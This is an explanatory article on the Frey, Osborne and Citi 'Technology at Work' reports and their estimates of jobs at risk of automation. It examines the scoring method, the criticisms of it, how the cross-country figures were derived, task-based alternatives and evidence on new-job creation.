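# The "Technology at Work" reports of Frey, Osborne and Citi (2015–2016) and their estimates of jobs at risk of automation

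## The two reports and how they scored a job's risk of automation

The *Technology at Work* reports are two studies of automation and employment that the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford and the bank Citi published together. Frey and Osborne's *Technology at Work* came out in February 2015, and *Technology at Work v2.0*, by Frey, Osborne and colleagues, followed in January 2016. Both build on Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. The best-known figures in the 2016 report are for other countries, including 77% for China and 85% for Ethiopia, but all are based on the scores that Frey and Osborne gave to American occupations in 2013.

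Carl Benedikt Frey trained as an economic historian, and Michael Osborne works on machine learning. They co-directed the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment, which the Oxford Martin School set up in January 2015 with Citi's support. Frey was also the Oxford Martin Citi Fellow. He and Osborne made the 47% estimate before the programme began.

Academics wrote only part of each report. In the first, Robert Buckland, Citi's chief global equity strategist, asks whether automation has been good for shareholders. In the second, Frey wrote the chapter on countries, while Citi's analysts and economists covered particular industries, productivity and inflation, and drew on a survey of the bank's institutional clients. Both reports carry a notice from Citi that says "This is not a research report". Banks use "research report" to mean analysis of securities, so the notice is mostly a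 disclaimer about investment advice, not a judgment of the scholarship. However, the scores had not passed peer review when either report appeared. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* accepted Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2016), the published version of their 2013 working paper, only in August 2016.

People have predicted mass technological unemployment since at least David Ricardo in 1821, and so far they have been wrong. Frey and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that this time is different: technology is changing faster, it is reaching a wider range of tasks, and most workers are not sharing in the gains. As evidence of faster change, they note that the spindle took 119 years on average to spread outside Europe, while the internet took seven. But in the same report they also note that labour productivity growth in advanced economies fell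 from 4% in 1965–75 to 1% in 2005–14, which is not what one would expect if technology were changing faster. They attribute the fall to poor measurement, delays and an uneven spread of the gains across firms. Frey and Osborne point out that each pound of growth in UK GDP came with about 90 pence of median wage growth between 1980 and 2000, but with 43 pence between 2000 and 2007. The evidence that technology is reaching a wider range of tasks is largely the 47% figure itself, so it depends on the accuracy of the scoring.

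### From 70 judgements to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database describing the skills and tasks of each occupation. They matched it to official employment statistics for 2010, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs, or 97% of the total.

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, working with a group of machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's O*NET description and gave it a 1 if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data existed, and a 0 if not. They allowed for the possibility of simplifying a task to suit a machine. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. Cashiers, data entry keyers, taxi drivers and loan officers got a 1, and clergy, lawyers and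 waiters got a 0.

Frey and Osborne then identified three bottlenecks that make a job hard to automate. Each was a human ability that engineers could not yet reproduce.

The first bottleneck is perception and manipulation. A robot could find its way around a warehouse or hospital designed for large wheeled objects, but it had more difficulty in a home cluttered with irregular ones. Frey and colleagues give the example of cleaning, which requires telling soil in a plant pot from the same soil spilled on the floor. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem. For example, Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon acquired in 2012, guided its warehouse robots with bar-code stickers on the floor.

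The second is creative intelligence. Frey and Osborne thought that a computer could produce something new fairly easily, and that the main obstacle was defining what makes a result valuable clearly enough to program it. The third, social intelligence, covers negotiation, persuasion and care, which depend on reading emotions as they happen and on a great deal of common sense that nobody has written down. By 2016 their best counterexample was the chatbot Eugene Goostman. In five-minute text conversations, it posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language and convinced a third of the judges that it was human.

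Frey and Osborne measured the bottlenecks with nine O*NET variables. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence. For eight of the nine, O*NET rates the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high. For the ninth, cramped work space, O*NET records how often a job involves it.

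Next came the statistics. Each occupation is now a point in a space with nine dimensions, and 70 of the points carry a label. Frey and Osborne assumed a hidden quantity *f*, which one can think of as the occupation's degree of automatability, and converted it into a probability with the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 3.5 gives about 0.97. They estimated *f* with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that, in the form they chose, gives similar values to points close together. An occupation therefore gets a high score if its nine ratings resemble those of several occupations labelled 1, and a score near 0.5 if they resemble nothing in the labelled set. Ordinary logistic regression is more rigid, because increasing a variable always moves the score in the same direction. The Gaussian process lets one variable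 matter only when another is high, which is plausible for jobs.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. Its average AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.894, while logistic regression scored 0.827. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then trained the classifier on all 70 labels and computed a score for all 702 occupations, including the 70 labelled ones, because they regarded the labels as noisy measurements that the model might correct.

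Cashiers, labelled 1, scored 0.97. Frey and Osborne explain that the work involves dealing with people but does not need much social intelligence. They called any occupation above 0.7 high risk and any below 0.3 low risk, so all US cashier jobs counted as high risk. By this count, 47% of US jobs were at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The estimate is occupation-based, meaning it assumes that everyone with the same job title faces the same risk. Later task-based studies dropped this assumption.

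In the 2015 report, Frey and Osborne used the scores to estimate the share of jobs at high risk in each industry. Accommodation and food services had the highest share, at 87%, compared with 62% in manufacturing and 10% in information. These figures cover only 98 million workers, because O*NET links an occupation to an industry only if at least a tenth of the occupation works there. The share in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting is surprisingly low, at 12%, and Frey and Osborne suggest that farms have already automated what they can. The low figure may instead reflect which workers the data counted. In the 2013 scores, farmers and other agricultural managers received 0.047 and most farm labourers 0.87, so the industry's figure depends heavily on how many of each were included.

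In a box in the 2016 report, Osborne describes a further analysis he did with Linda Perkio. They kept the 70 labels but replaced the nine chosen variables with 67 of O*NET's 277, leaving out those with too much missing data. Originality was the best single predictor of the labels by a clear margin. The best pair was Originality and Service Orientation, which O*NET defines as actively looking for ways to help people. Some variables were nearly useless alone but helped when combined with others. Gross Body Coordination, for example, improved the predictions when Originality was also included.

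Osborne takes this as support for the creative and social bottlenecks, and it does answer one complaint, that he and Frey had hand-picked the nine variables. But the support is weaker than it looks, because the labels are the same as before. If the people who labelled the jobs already believed that creative jobs were safe, originality will be the best predictor of their labels, regardless of what machines can do.

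### What "at risk" meant

Frey and Osborne described high-risk jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. That number would depend on factors they left out, including wages, the price of machines, regulation, political resistance, and technical progress that is hard to predict. They also left out cases where a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for other tasks.

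The 2016 report keeps to this definition, counting a job as automatable if a computer could do the work, whether or not one does. Frey and colleagues again use cashiers as the example. Self-service tills have displaced many of them, but the United States still had more than 3 million. The cashiers' score of 0.97 therefore does not mean that a given cashier had a 97% chance of being out of work by some date.

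Readers had some reason to take the estimate for a forecast. The explanation about cashiers is on page 15 of the 2016 report, while the infographic near the front presents the country figures under a heading about "the risk of jobs being replaced by automation". The 2013 paper is also inconsistent. In it, Frey and Osborne suggest that the probabilities can serve as a rough timeline, with high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also see two waves of automation in the results, with a plateau between them, because many occupations score near 1 or near 0 and fewer fall in the middle.

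The method does not seem to support a timeline. The labelling question was about the state of the art at the time, and no variable in the model represents time. "A decade or two" is Frey and Osborne's own judgement of how long the bottlenecks would last. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, offer a simpler explanation of the two waves. A logistic model trained on labels split almost evenly between 1 and 0 will tend to push its predictions towards 0 and 1.

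### Problems with the labels

The whole calculation rests on 70 judgements, and little has been published about how the group made them. Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, note that Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the experts' opinions. The size of the group is also unclear. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) puts it at 70 machine-learning experts, but the 2013 paper mentions only "a group of ML researchers", and 70 is the number of occupations the group judged.

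The group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations fully automatable, and some of those labels are difficult to defend. Coelli and Borland's main example is accountants and auditors, whose O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, advising managers on changes to operations, and designing accounting systems. The label was correct only if equipment available in 2013 could do every one of these tasks. Later advances in AI don't justify the label, because the question was about the technology of the time.

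Coelli and Borland also object that the question told the group to assume the data existed, which left out the work of collecting it. Of the 13 occupations labelled automatable that economists would class as non-routine and cognitive, such as loan officers and cost estimators, 12 are ones in which "getting information" is of average or above-average importance. This seems to me their best objection to the labelling, because it identifies a specific error and the direction in which it biases the labels. Their suggestion that technologists tend to overrate technology is reasonable, but they support it with analogies from surgery and psychology and have no evidence about this group.

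Frey and Osborne anticipated some of this. In the 2013 paper they argue that labelling only the clearest cases limits the bias, that the O*NET variables can correct mistaken labels, and that the 100 random splits show the results do not depend on any few occupations. The splits do support that last claim, but predicting half of the labels from the other half shows only that the group labelled jobs consistently, and the labels could still be wrong. If the group's members overestimated how easily office work in general could be automated, the classifier would reproduce the mistake and still get a high AUC.

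In correcting the labels, the model moved six of the 70 labelled occupations to the opposite side of 0.5. Waiters and waitresses went from a 0 to 0.94, so all of their jobs count towards the 47%. Hunters and trappers went from a 0 to 0.77, and surveyors from a 1 to 0.38. Either the group was wrong about these jobs, in which case its most confident judgements were not so reliable, or it was right and the nine variables miss something that matters about them. Both possibilities cast doubt on the estimates for the other 632 occupations, which had no label to check against.

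Coelli and Borland found that, across 698 occupations, all three variables for the perception and manipulation bottleneck rise with the predicted probability of automation. If these skills were a bottleneck, jobs that need more of them should score lower. Frey and Osborne's own averages show the same pattern, with manual dexterity at 22 in low-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk ones and 36 in high-risk ones. Part of the explanation is that jobs that need skilled hands often need little originality or persuasion, and a simple comparison mixes these effects together. When Coelli and Borland put all nine variables into one logistic regression on the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped work space did lower the chance that a job was labelled automatable, as the theory implies, although finger dexterity and negotiation raised it. The physical bottleneck is therefore present in the labels,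 but it is much weaker and less regular than the creative and social ones, and the final scores mostly don't show it.

Brandes and Wattenhofer, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, tested Frey and Osborne's scores another way. They used a linear program to break each job's score down into scores for its tasks. The task scores, weighted by the time each task takes, had to add up to the job's score, and tasks that O*NET lists as related had to get scores as similar as possible. Then they left out one job at a time and predicted its score from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the prediction fell within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's figure.

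One exception is compensation and benefits managers, whose probability of automation is 96% in the 2013 paper but 9.1% when predicted from related tasks. Brandes and Wattenhofer went through the job's tasks by hand and preferred their own estimate. The 2013 appendix gives more reason to doubt the 96%, since it puts human resources managers at 0.55% and the specialists who handle compensation and benefits at 47%. The one large difference in the other direction was for first-line supervisors of production workers, at 1.6% in the 2013 paper and 83% in the prediction. Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true figure for these supervisors lay somewhere in between.

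This exercise can find scores that are inconsistent with those of similar jobs, but it can't show whether the scores are too high overall, because it is based on the original scores. It also produces some odd task scores. For judges, it rates writing decisions on cases as fully automatable, but researching legal issues and writing opinions on them as not automatable at all.

The cut-off of 0.7, the last choice in the method, affects the result more than one might expect. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk for a range of cut-offs, first with Frey and Osborne's scores and then with two logistic models they fitted to the same 70 labels. Their total at 0.7 is slightly above 47% because their figures leave out the self-employed.

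| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores | Simple logistic model | Extended logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

There is no theoretical reason to set the cut-off at 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8, and moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 changes the estimate by 17 percentage points. At Frey and Osborne's cut-off, the simpler models in the table give higher totals than the Gaussian process, so they did not get a large number by choosing an elaborate classifier.

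Later researchers changed the labelling. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert* describes a survey of more than 150 researchers in machine learning, robotics and automation, which produced over 4,500 judgements. The respondents rated how far existing technology could automate specific tasks, not whole occupations.

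## How the figures for China, India, Ethiopia and the OECD were calculated

The figures for other countries all come from one bar chart in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, whose theme was digital technology. The chart covers 41 economies, most of them poor or middle-income, plus an average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. World Bank staff applied Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations to employment data from other countries' surveys and statistics, without reassessing what machines could do in workplaces there.

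Each country has two figures. The unadjusted share reflects technical feasibility alone, while the adjusted share also allows for the time new technology takes to reach poorer countries. Frey and colleagues reproduced the unadjusted shares, which run from 55% in Uzbekistan to 85% in Ethiopia. The share is 65% in Argentina and Nigeria, 67% in South Africa, 69% in India, 72% in Thailand and 77% in China. The OECD average is 57%.

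The World Bank refers readers to a background paper by Monroy-Taborda, Moreno and Santos for details of the method. It lists the paper as forthcoming, but the paper does not appear to have been published. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many occupational groups the staff used, how they matched American job titles to foreign ones, or what formula they used to lower the percentages to account for adoption lags.

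### Averages labelled as shares

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability of computerization above 0.7. The World Bank seems to have calculated an average probability instead. The note under its chart describes the unadjusted figures as Frey and Osborne's probabilities "weighted by employment", which normally means an average. The note to another chart in the same chapter describes the lag-adjusted version as the probability of "an average job being computerized".

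The average risk score of a country's workers can differ a good deal from the share of workers at high risk. If half of the workers are in jobs scored 0.9, 30% in jobs scored 0.6 and 20% in jobs scored 0.1, the average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, or 65%. But only the first group is above 0.7, so the share at high risk is 50%.

Frey and colleagues described the World Bank's figures as the share of employment at "high risk", and called those for China and India the "equivalent figures" to the American 47%. If the Bank calculated averages rather than shares, the figures are not equivalent. The confusion started with the Bank, which labelled the axis of its chart as a share of employment.

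How much this matters can be checked for the United States, because Coelli and Borland's counts for cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 sort the jobs into bands. If every job gets the lowest score in its band, and jobs below 0.5 get zero, the average is still 50%. With more realistic values (the middle of each band, and 0.1 for jobs below 0.5), it is about 57%.

That is the same as the OECD figure, so the apparent ten-point gap between the OECD and the United States probably comes mostly from comparing an average with a count. There may still be a real difference, since the United States is richer than the typical OECD member and richer countries tend to have lower scores, but it cannot be measured from these two numbers.

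### Aggregation bias

In the first *Technology at Work* report, Citi (2015), Frey and Osborne had cautioned that the 47% could not be transferred directly to other countries, and they had criticised a study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel that tried to do so. Bruegel's *54% of EU jobs at risk of computerisation* (2014) had put the figure for the European Union at 54%. According to Bruegel's *The computerisation of European jobs*, the researchers translated each American occupation code into the international classification, ISCO, and combined the scores with employment data from the International Labour Organization. Those data sorted workers into only 22 groups.

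A simple average of occupation scores can misstate the risk for a broad group when the jobs within it differ in score and number of workers. If a group contains two occupations, scored 0.9 and 0.1, and nine-tenths of its workers are in the second, the simple average is 0.5 but the average worker scores 0.18. Frey and Osborne thought such errors had inflated Bruegel's figures, because the high-scoring occupations within a group probably employ fewer people. They compared Bruegel's results with national studies that used finer classifications.

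| Country | Bruegel (22 groups) | National studies |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 51% | 36% (410 occupations) |
| Sweden | 47% | 53% (109 occupations); 37% (353 occupations) |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 35% (369 occupations) |

The most detailed study for each country gives a figure 10 to 15 points below Bruegel's, which supports the warning. For Sweden, however, the study with 109 occupations gives a higher figure than Bruegel does with 22 groups, so moderately more detail does not reliably reduce the error.

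It is unclear whether the warning applies to the 2016 figures, because the World Bank does not give the level of occupational detail behind its automation chart. When its staff calculated how much workers in each occupation use computers, they used the three-digit level of the ISCO classification. That level has about 130 groups, which is closer to the 109 in the Swedish study than to the 702 American occupations. If the Bank averaged the detailed occupations within each group, grouping would not distort the figures as long as staff weighted each occupation by the number of people who hold it in that country. But a survey that records only the broad group does not contain those numbers, so staff would have had to use equal weights or American ones.

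Six countries appear in both Bruegel's results and the World Bank's chart. Bruegel put Latvia and Malta at 51%, Lithuania at 52%, Bulgaria at 57%, Croatia at 58% and Romania at 62%. In Frey and colleagues' version of the chart, no country is below 55%, and Romania's figure is higher than South Africa's 67%. Some of the difference may again come from the choice of measure. Still, a year after Frey and Osborne had called Bruegel's figures overstated, the second report gave higher figures for at least four of the six countries and did not repeat the warning.

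### American scores for Ethiopian farms

Ethiopia's 85% depends mainly on the score given to farming, which employs most of the country's workers. The American scores available were 0.047 for farmers and 0.87 for farm labourers, but a smallholder who ploughs with oxen is not much like either. The World Bank used a category of "subsistence farmers", which the American classification does not have, so its staff must have borrowed a score from another occupation.

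The staff must have given most Ethiopian farmers a high score, probably near the labourers' 0.87, for the country's average to reach 85%. Even if every other worker scored 1, the average could be that high only if fewer than 16% of workers had the American farmers' score of 0.047. If 70% of workers were smallholders and the staff had given them all the American farmers' score, the average could not have exceeded 33%, and Ethiopia would have been at the bottom of the chart instead of the top.

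A high score for farm work is defensible. The World Bank notes that the United States had 12 million farmworkers in 1910 and 700,000 a century later, so machines can clearly do most of what they did. But those machines were mostly tractors and harvesters, while the *Technology at Work* reports are about advances in machine learning and robotics. Much of Ethiopia's 85% seems to reflect how little twentieth-century technology its farms had adopted.

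Farming is the most extreme case, but other jobs also differ between countries. A machine operator in a highly automated American plant may spend the day on a few repetitive tasks, while someone with the same job title in a poorer country may do more varied work by hand. The World Bank had surveys that asked urban workers in developing countries about their jobs. It used them to measure computer use at work (about a third of those workers used a computer), but kept the American scores for the probability of automation.

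### Adoption lags and cheap labour

To calculate the adjusted shares, the World Bank lowered each country's share to account for delays in adopting technology, using the lags for earlier technologies. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how long past inventions took to reach different parts of the world. Frey and colleagues give two of their examples: steam and motor ships took 131 years to reach Indonesia after their adoption in Britain, and the computer took 11 years to reach Vietnam from the United States.

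The Bank printed the adjusted shares as bars without numbers. The Washington think tank Brookings redrew some of them in *Jobs and Automation* (2017), also without numbers. *May Day and the future of labor in Africa*, a Brookings commentary on that chart, gives Ethiopia's adjusted share as 45%. This is probably an imprecise reading of the chart, because the same commentary puts Thailand's unadjusted share above 75%, while Citi prints 72%. The adjustment lowers the OECD's figure much less than Ethiopia's, and some African countries end up below the OECD.

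The drop from 85% to 45% is large and hard to interpret. The lag is measured in years, but Frey and Osborne's scores have no dates attached. Using the lag to reduce the scores requires an assumption about how quickly automation would otherwise proceed, and the World Bank does not state one. The adjusted figures also leave out wages, although the chart's title mentions lower wages as a moderating factor.

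Comin and Mestieri's main finding was that lags had become much shorter over two centuries, while countries had come to differ more in how widely people used a technology once it arrived. By their estimate, which Frey and colleagues cite, these growing differences in use explain 82% of the growth in income differences between Western and other countries since 1820. An adjustment based only on past lags may therefore overstate how long the first robots take to reach a country and understate how long they take to spread to most of its workplaces.

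Frey and colleagues charted only the unadjusted shares. They say in the text, but not in the infographic, that automating many jobs in developing countries is not yet worthwhile because labour is cheap. Their example is cotton production in the eighteenth century, which was at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of machines. Citi's analysts estimated that an industrial robot in China already paid for itself in under two years, so low wages were a much weaker barrier to automation there than in Ethiopia.

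The World Bank did not think most developing countries needed to worry about large net job losses in the short term. It cited research that found no net fall in employment between 1980 and 2007 in the US local labour markets most susceptible to automation. It also noted that bank branches and bank employment grew while cash machines spread. It expected automation to come faster where wages were rising or where manufacturing and offshored work employed many people. But according to Brookings, the Bank's president, Jim Kim, warned in spring 2017 that automation would eliminate two-thirds of existing jobs in developing countries, though he gave no timeline.

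### Would automation close the factory route to growth?

Frey's main worry about poor countries in the 2016 report was that they would never get the factory jobs that had made other countries richer. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore caught up with the West by moving workers into manufacturing and then into more advanced industries. If factories need few workers, the next countries to industrialise cannot do the same on that scale.

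The evidence comes largely from the economist Dani Rodrik. Manufacturing's share of employment rises as a country develops and then falls, and Rodrik found that the peak has become lower, a pattern he called "premature deindustrialisation". In the United Kingdom, the share reached 45% just before the First World War. In Brazil and India, Frey and colleagues report, it peaked at no more than 15%. In the three decades to 2008, the share barely changed in Africa, at just over 6%, while in Asia it rose from 11% to 16%.

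Automation in rich countries affects factories in poor ones because manufacturers sell on world markets and can standardise their processes in a way that farmers, who depend on soil and weather, cannot. Competition therefore pushes factories everywhere towards similar methods, which use fewer workers than they once did. Robots also weaken the reason for moving production abroad, since a firm with an automated factory gains less from low wages and can produce nearer its customers. China had become the largest market for industrial automation, partly because its government wanted to stop production from leaving for cheaper countries.

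The decline in peak manufacturing employment is well documented, but its cause is less clear. In Frey and colleagues' chart, employment peaked in Brazil in 1986 and in India in 2002, before the recent advances in machine learning. Automation of domestic factories does not explain why some countries lost manufacturing output as well as jobs. Rodrik attributes these losses to trade, because countries that were poor at manufacturing opened their markets and imported the goods instead. Frey accepts this as a complementary cause.

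There was little evidence in 2016 that production was returning to rich countries. Citi found that 70% of the institutional clients it surveyed expected automation and 3D printing to bring manufacturing closer to home, but the survey measured only investors' expectations. In the same report, Citi economist Johanna Chua shows that the spread of production across borders had begun to slow before the 2008 financial crisis. One reason was that China was making more of its own components, which can happen without any factory moving back to America or Europe.

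Frey discusses services as an alternative route, but thinks many low-skill services are becoming automatable too. Chua is more hopeful about India and the Philippines. She calculates that in emerging Asia, about 82% of the value of exported services is created within the exporting country, compared with 65% for manufactured goods.

The argument about premature deindustrialisation could be right even if the World Bank's figures of 77% and 85% were badly wrong. Those figures cover existing jobs, which in Ethiopia were mostly on farms, whereas the argument is about factory jobs that never appear.

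### The task-based estimates

The most influential criticism of Frey and Osborne's method came in two papers for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), which covered 21 OECD countries, and Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), which covered 32. The Pathways Commission's *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019) lists both among the main studies in the field. Both papers used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks individual workers what they do in their jobs, so two people with the same job title could receive different scores.

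Arntz and colleagues began with Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations. They estimated how those scores related to the tasks and other characteristics of American workers in the survey, and used that relationship to predict a probability for each worker in every country. They kept the 0.7 cut-off, and 9% of workers were above it, both on average across the countries and in the US. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespersons a score of 0.92, for example, but only 4% of those in the survey did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues also thought large job losses "unlikely", as Schlögl and Sumner (2020) note in *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*.

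Nedelkoska and Quintini started from the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled by hand and estimated a new model from workers' survey answers. They estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The median job had a probability of 48%.

That median suggests that the gap between 47% and 14% is less dramatic than it looks. Frey and Osborne's scores bunch near 0 and 1, while the task-based scores cluster in the middle, so far fewer workers pass a cut-off of 0.7 even though the typical job still has roughly even odds of being automated. The clustering is partly real, because most jobs mix tasks that machines can and can't do, and partly statistical, because a regression that only partly explains the scores will predict values closer to the average. Neither paper completely separates these two causes.

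Frey and Osborne replied in an April 2018 article for the Oxford Martin School. They pointed out that the lower estimates relied on their own scores or labels. They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had included personal characteristics such as sex, age, education and income in the model. This is fair if the question is what a machine can do, because a taxi driver with a degree is no harder to replace than one without. But it does not answer the main criticism, that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne added that they had never meant to predict mass unemployment.

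Their point about shared data applies widely. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used a separate survey of European employees with detailed descriptions of their jobs, but built on the methods of Frey and Osborne and the two OECD papers. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than if each had measured automatability independently.

In its *World Development Report 2019*, the World Bank stressed how far the estimates disagreed. They ranged from 2% to 41% for Bolivia, 5% to 56% for Lithuania and 6% to 55% for Japan. Bolivia's unadjusted share in the 2016 chart had been at least 67%.

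The older figures kept circulating, often with a changed meaning. A table in *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* says the Citi work found that China "will lose 77% of jobs to automation". *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018) converts the World Bank's estimate of two-thirds for developing countries into 1.8 billion jobs, though it describes these jobs only as susceptible to automation. Frey's online summary (2019), in *Technology at Work v4.0*, gives the average risk as 57% in the OECD, "including India at 69% and China at 77%", although neither country belongs to the OECD.

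## New jobs and the differences between cities

The estimates so far cover only existing jobs. Whether automation reduces employment also depends on how many new jobs appear. Both *Technology at Work* reports argue that digital technology had created very few new jobs, mostly in cities that already had many graduates.

### How many people worked in new industries

The evidence comes from *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (2015), by Thor Berger, an economic historian at Lund University, and Frey. They compared the 2000 and 2010 editions of the US Census Bureau's index of industries, which lists about 22,000 titles. They found 283 titles that appeared only in the 2010 edition, and removed by hand those that did not come from new technology. For example, they removed yam production because it was new only to the United States. The 71 titles they kept included wind farms, social networking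 services and internet auction sites.

Census surveys record a worker's industry only in broader categories, so Berger and Frey could not count the people in each new industry. Lin (2009) faced the same problem with occupations in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* and assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in a category. Two-thirds of the titles under electronic auctions were new, so on this assumption two-thirds of the people in that category worked in new industries. Adding up all the categories, Berger and Frey estimated that about 0.5% of US workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed a decade earlier.

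In the working-paper version, Berger and Frey (2014) say that this estimate is probably too high, because new industries tend to start small. But when Lin checked the assumption against a 1971 survey, new job titles had more workers than old ones in the same category, so it is hard to know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The hand-sorting also left in at least one doubtful title, "computer programming service", which firms had been selling for decades. It was counted among the new titles in computer systems design, an industry that employed 1.34% of US workers. New titles made up 7.1% of the industry's titles, so the industry contributes about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of the total.

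Both reports say that workers in new industries earned more than twice the US median wage. The 2014 working paper shows that this compares a mean with a median. The mean wage was $67,146 in categories with any new titles and $44,333 across all industries, so the ratio between the two means is about 1.5. The $67,146 figure covers everyone in those categories, including the many people whose industries were not new.

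### Had job creation slowed down?

The 2016 report puts the 0.5% next to Lin's estimates for earlier decades and describes a downward trend.

| Year | What counted as new | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Occupations not listed in 1965 | 8.5% |
| 1990 | Occupations not listed in 1977 | 8.2% |
| 2000 | Occupations not listed in 1990 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | Technology industries not listed in 2000 | 0.5% |

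Frey and colleagues caution in a footnote that Lin's estimates are "not necessarily directly comparable". This understates the problem, because the last row counts industries while the others count occupations. A web designer at a bank in 2000 was in a new occupation but an old industry, so only Lin's method would include that job. Berger and Frey also discarded three-quarters of the new titles they found. Much of the drop from 4.4% to 0.5% must come from these differences.

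The earlier fall, from 8.2% to 4.4%, is also uncertain. Lin warned against comparing the years directly, because the 1980 and 1990 figures rely on a Labor Department dictionary of occupations and the 2000 figure on a Census Bureau index. The periods also differ in length. Per year, the share falls from about 0.63 to 0.44 percentage points, a drop of 30% instead of nearly half. The 1990 result also depends heavily on the method used to identify new titles. Lin's preferred list for that year had 830 and an alternative list had only 89, whereas the two lists for 2000 had 840 and 814.

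Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* They identified who was in new work from the job descriptions that people wrote on their own census and survey forms, so they did not have to assume that new work was spread evenly. They point out that the older method treats a new occupation as reaching its full size at once, when in practice it grows gradually and may later fade. If the same is true of industries, the 0.5% figure may overstate employment in new industries in 2010 and still be a poor guide to how many people those industries would eventually employ.

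MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026) reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, or a little under 4 percentage points per decade. An earlier study by the same group, *New Frontiers*, found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. Both results suggest that 0.5% is a poor guide to how much new work the economy creates, though neither rules out a slowdown in the 2000s.

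Later research mostly agrees with Frey and Osborne about who gets the new jobs. According to *New Frontiers*, new work between 1940 and 1980 was mainly in middle-paid production and clerical jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues found that people in new work are younger and better educated than others in the same detailed occupation and industry, and that they earn more, though this premium shrinks as the skills become common.

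New industries are only one source of new jobs. In the 2016 report, Citi's Elizabeth Curmi cites projections that US healthcare would add more than 4 million jobs between 2012 and 2022, compared with about 650,000 in computing occupations. Frey and colleagues cite the economist Enrico Moretti's estimate that each additional technology job in a city leads to about five more in local services.

### The stagnation argument

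In the 2015 report, Frey and Osborne suggested that the lack of new jobs could become a problem for the whole economy. They drew on the theory of "secular stagnation", which the American economist Alvin Hansen developed during the Great Depression. Hansen thought that if population growth slowed and new inventions needed less investment, people would save more than businesses wanted to invest. Spending would then fall short of what the economy could produce, and growth would remain slow.

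In Frey and Osborne's version, the need for investment can fall even if innovation does not slow down. A digital firm can be inventive and valuable while buying very little equipment, so it creates little work for the people who make it. Their example is WhatsApp, which started with $250,000 of seed funding and had 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $19 billion. Meanwhile, automation moves income towards profits and high earners, who save more of it, so savings rise as the need for investment falls.

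WhatsApp is a weak example because it could stay small only by relying on smartphones and mobile networks that other companies had already paid for. The price Facebook paid for it may not mean much either. In the same report, Citi's Robert Buckland calculated that Facebook paid $345 million per employee, while Gap, a clothing retailer with a similar total value, was worth $124,000 per employee. Buckland suspected a bubble in some technology stocks. The assumption that digital firms need little capital also looks weaker now, since large AI models require expensive data centres.

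Citi's economists Joe Seydl and Ebrahim Rahbari, also writing in the 2015 report, agreed that technology could weaken spending by shifting income to people who save more. But they thought this was "probably not" why economies were weak at the time. They blamed the 2008 financial crisis, which had left households and firms still paying off debt. They also noted that productivity growth had not sped up, so economies were falling short of their potential because spending was weak, not because technology had raised that potential.

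The point about productivity does not refute Frey and Osborne, since too little investment would also show up as weak spending. The debt explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the timing, whereas digital firms had needed little capital for years before 2008.

### New work in skilled cities

The 2015 report illustrates the gap between cities by comparing Menlo Park and Visalia, both in California. In the 1960s they had similar crime rates and school quality. By the 2010s half of Menlo Park's residents had a degree, while Visalia had the second-lowest share of college-educated workers in the country.

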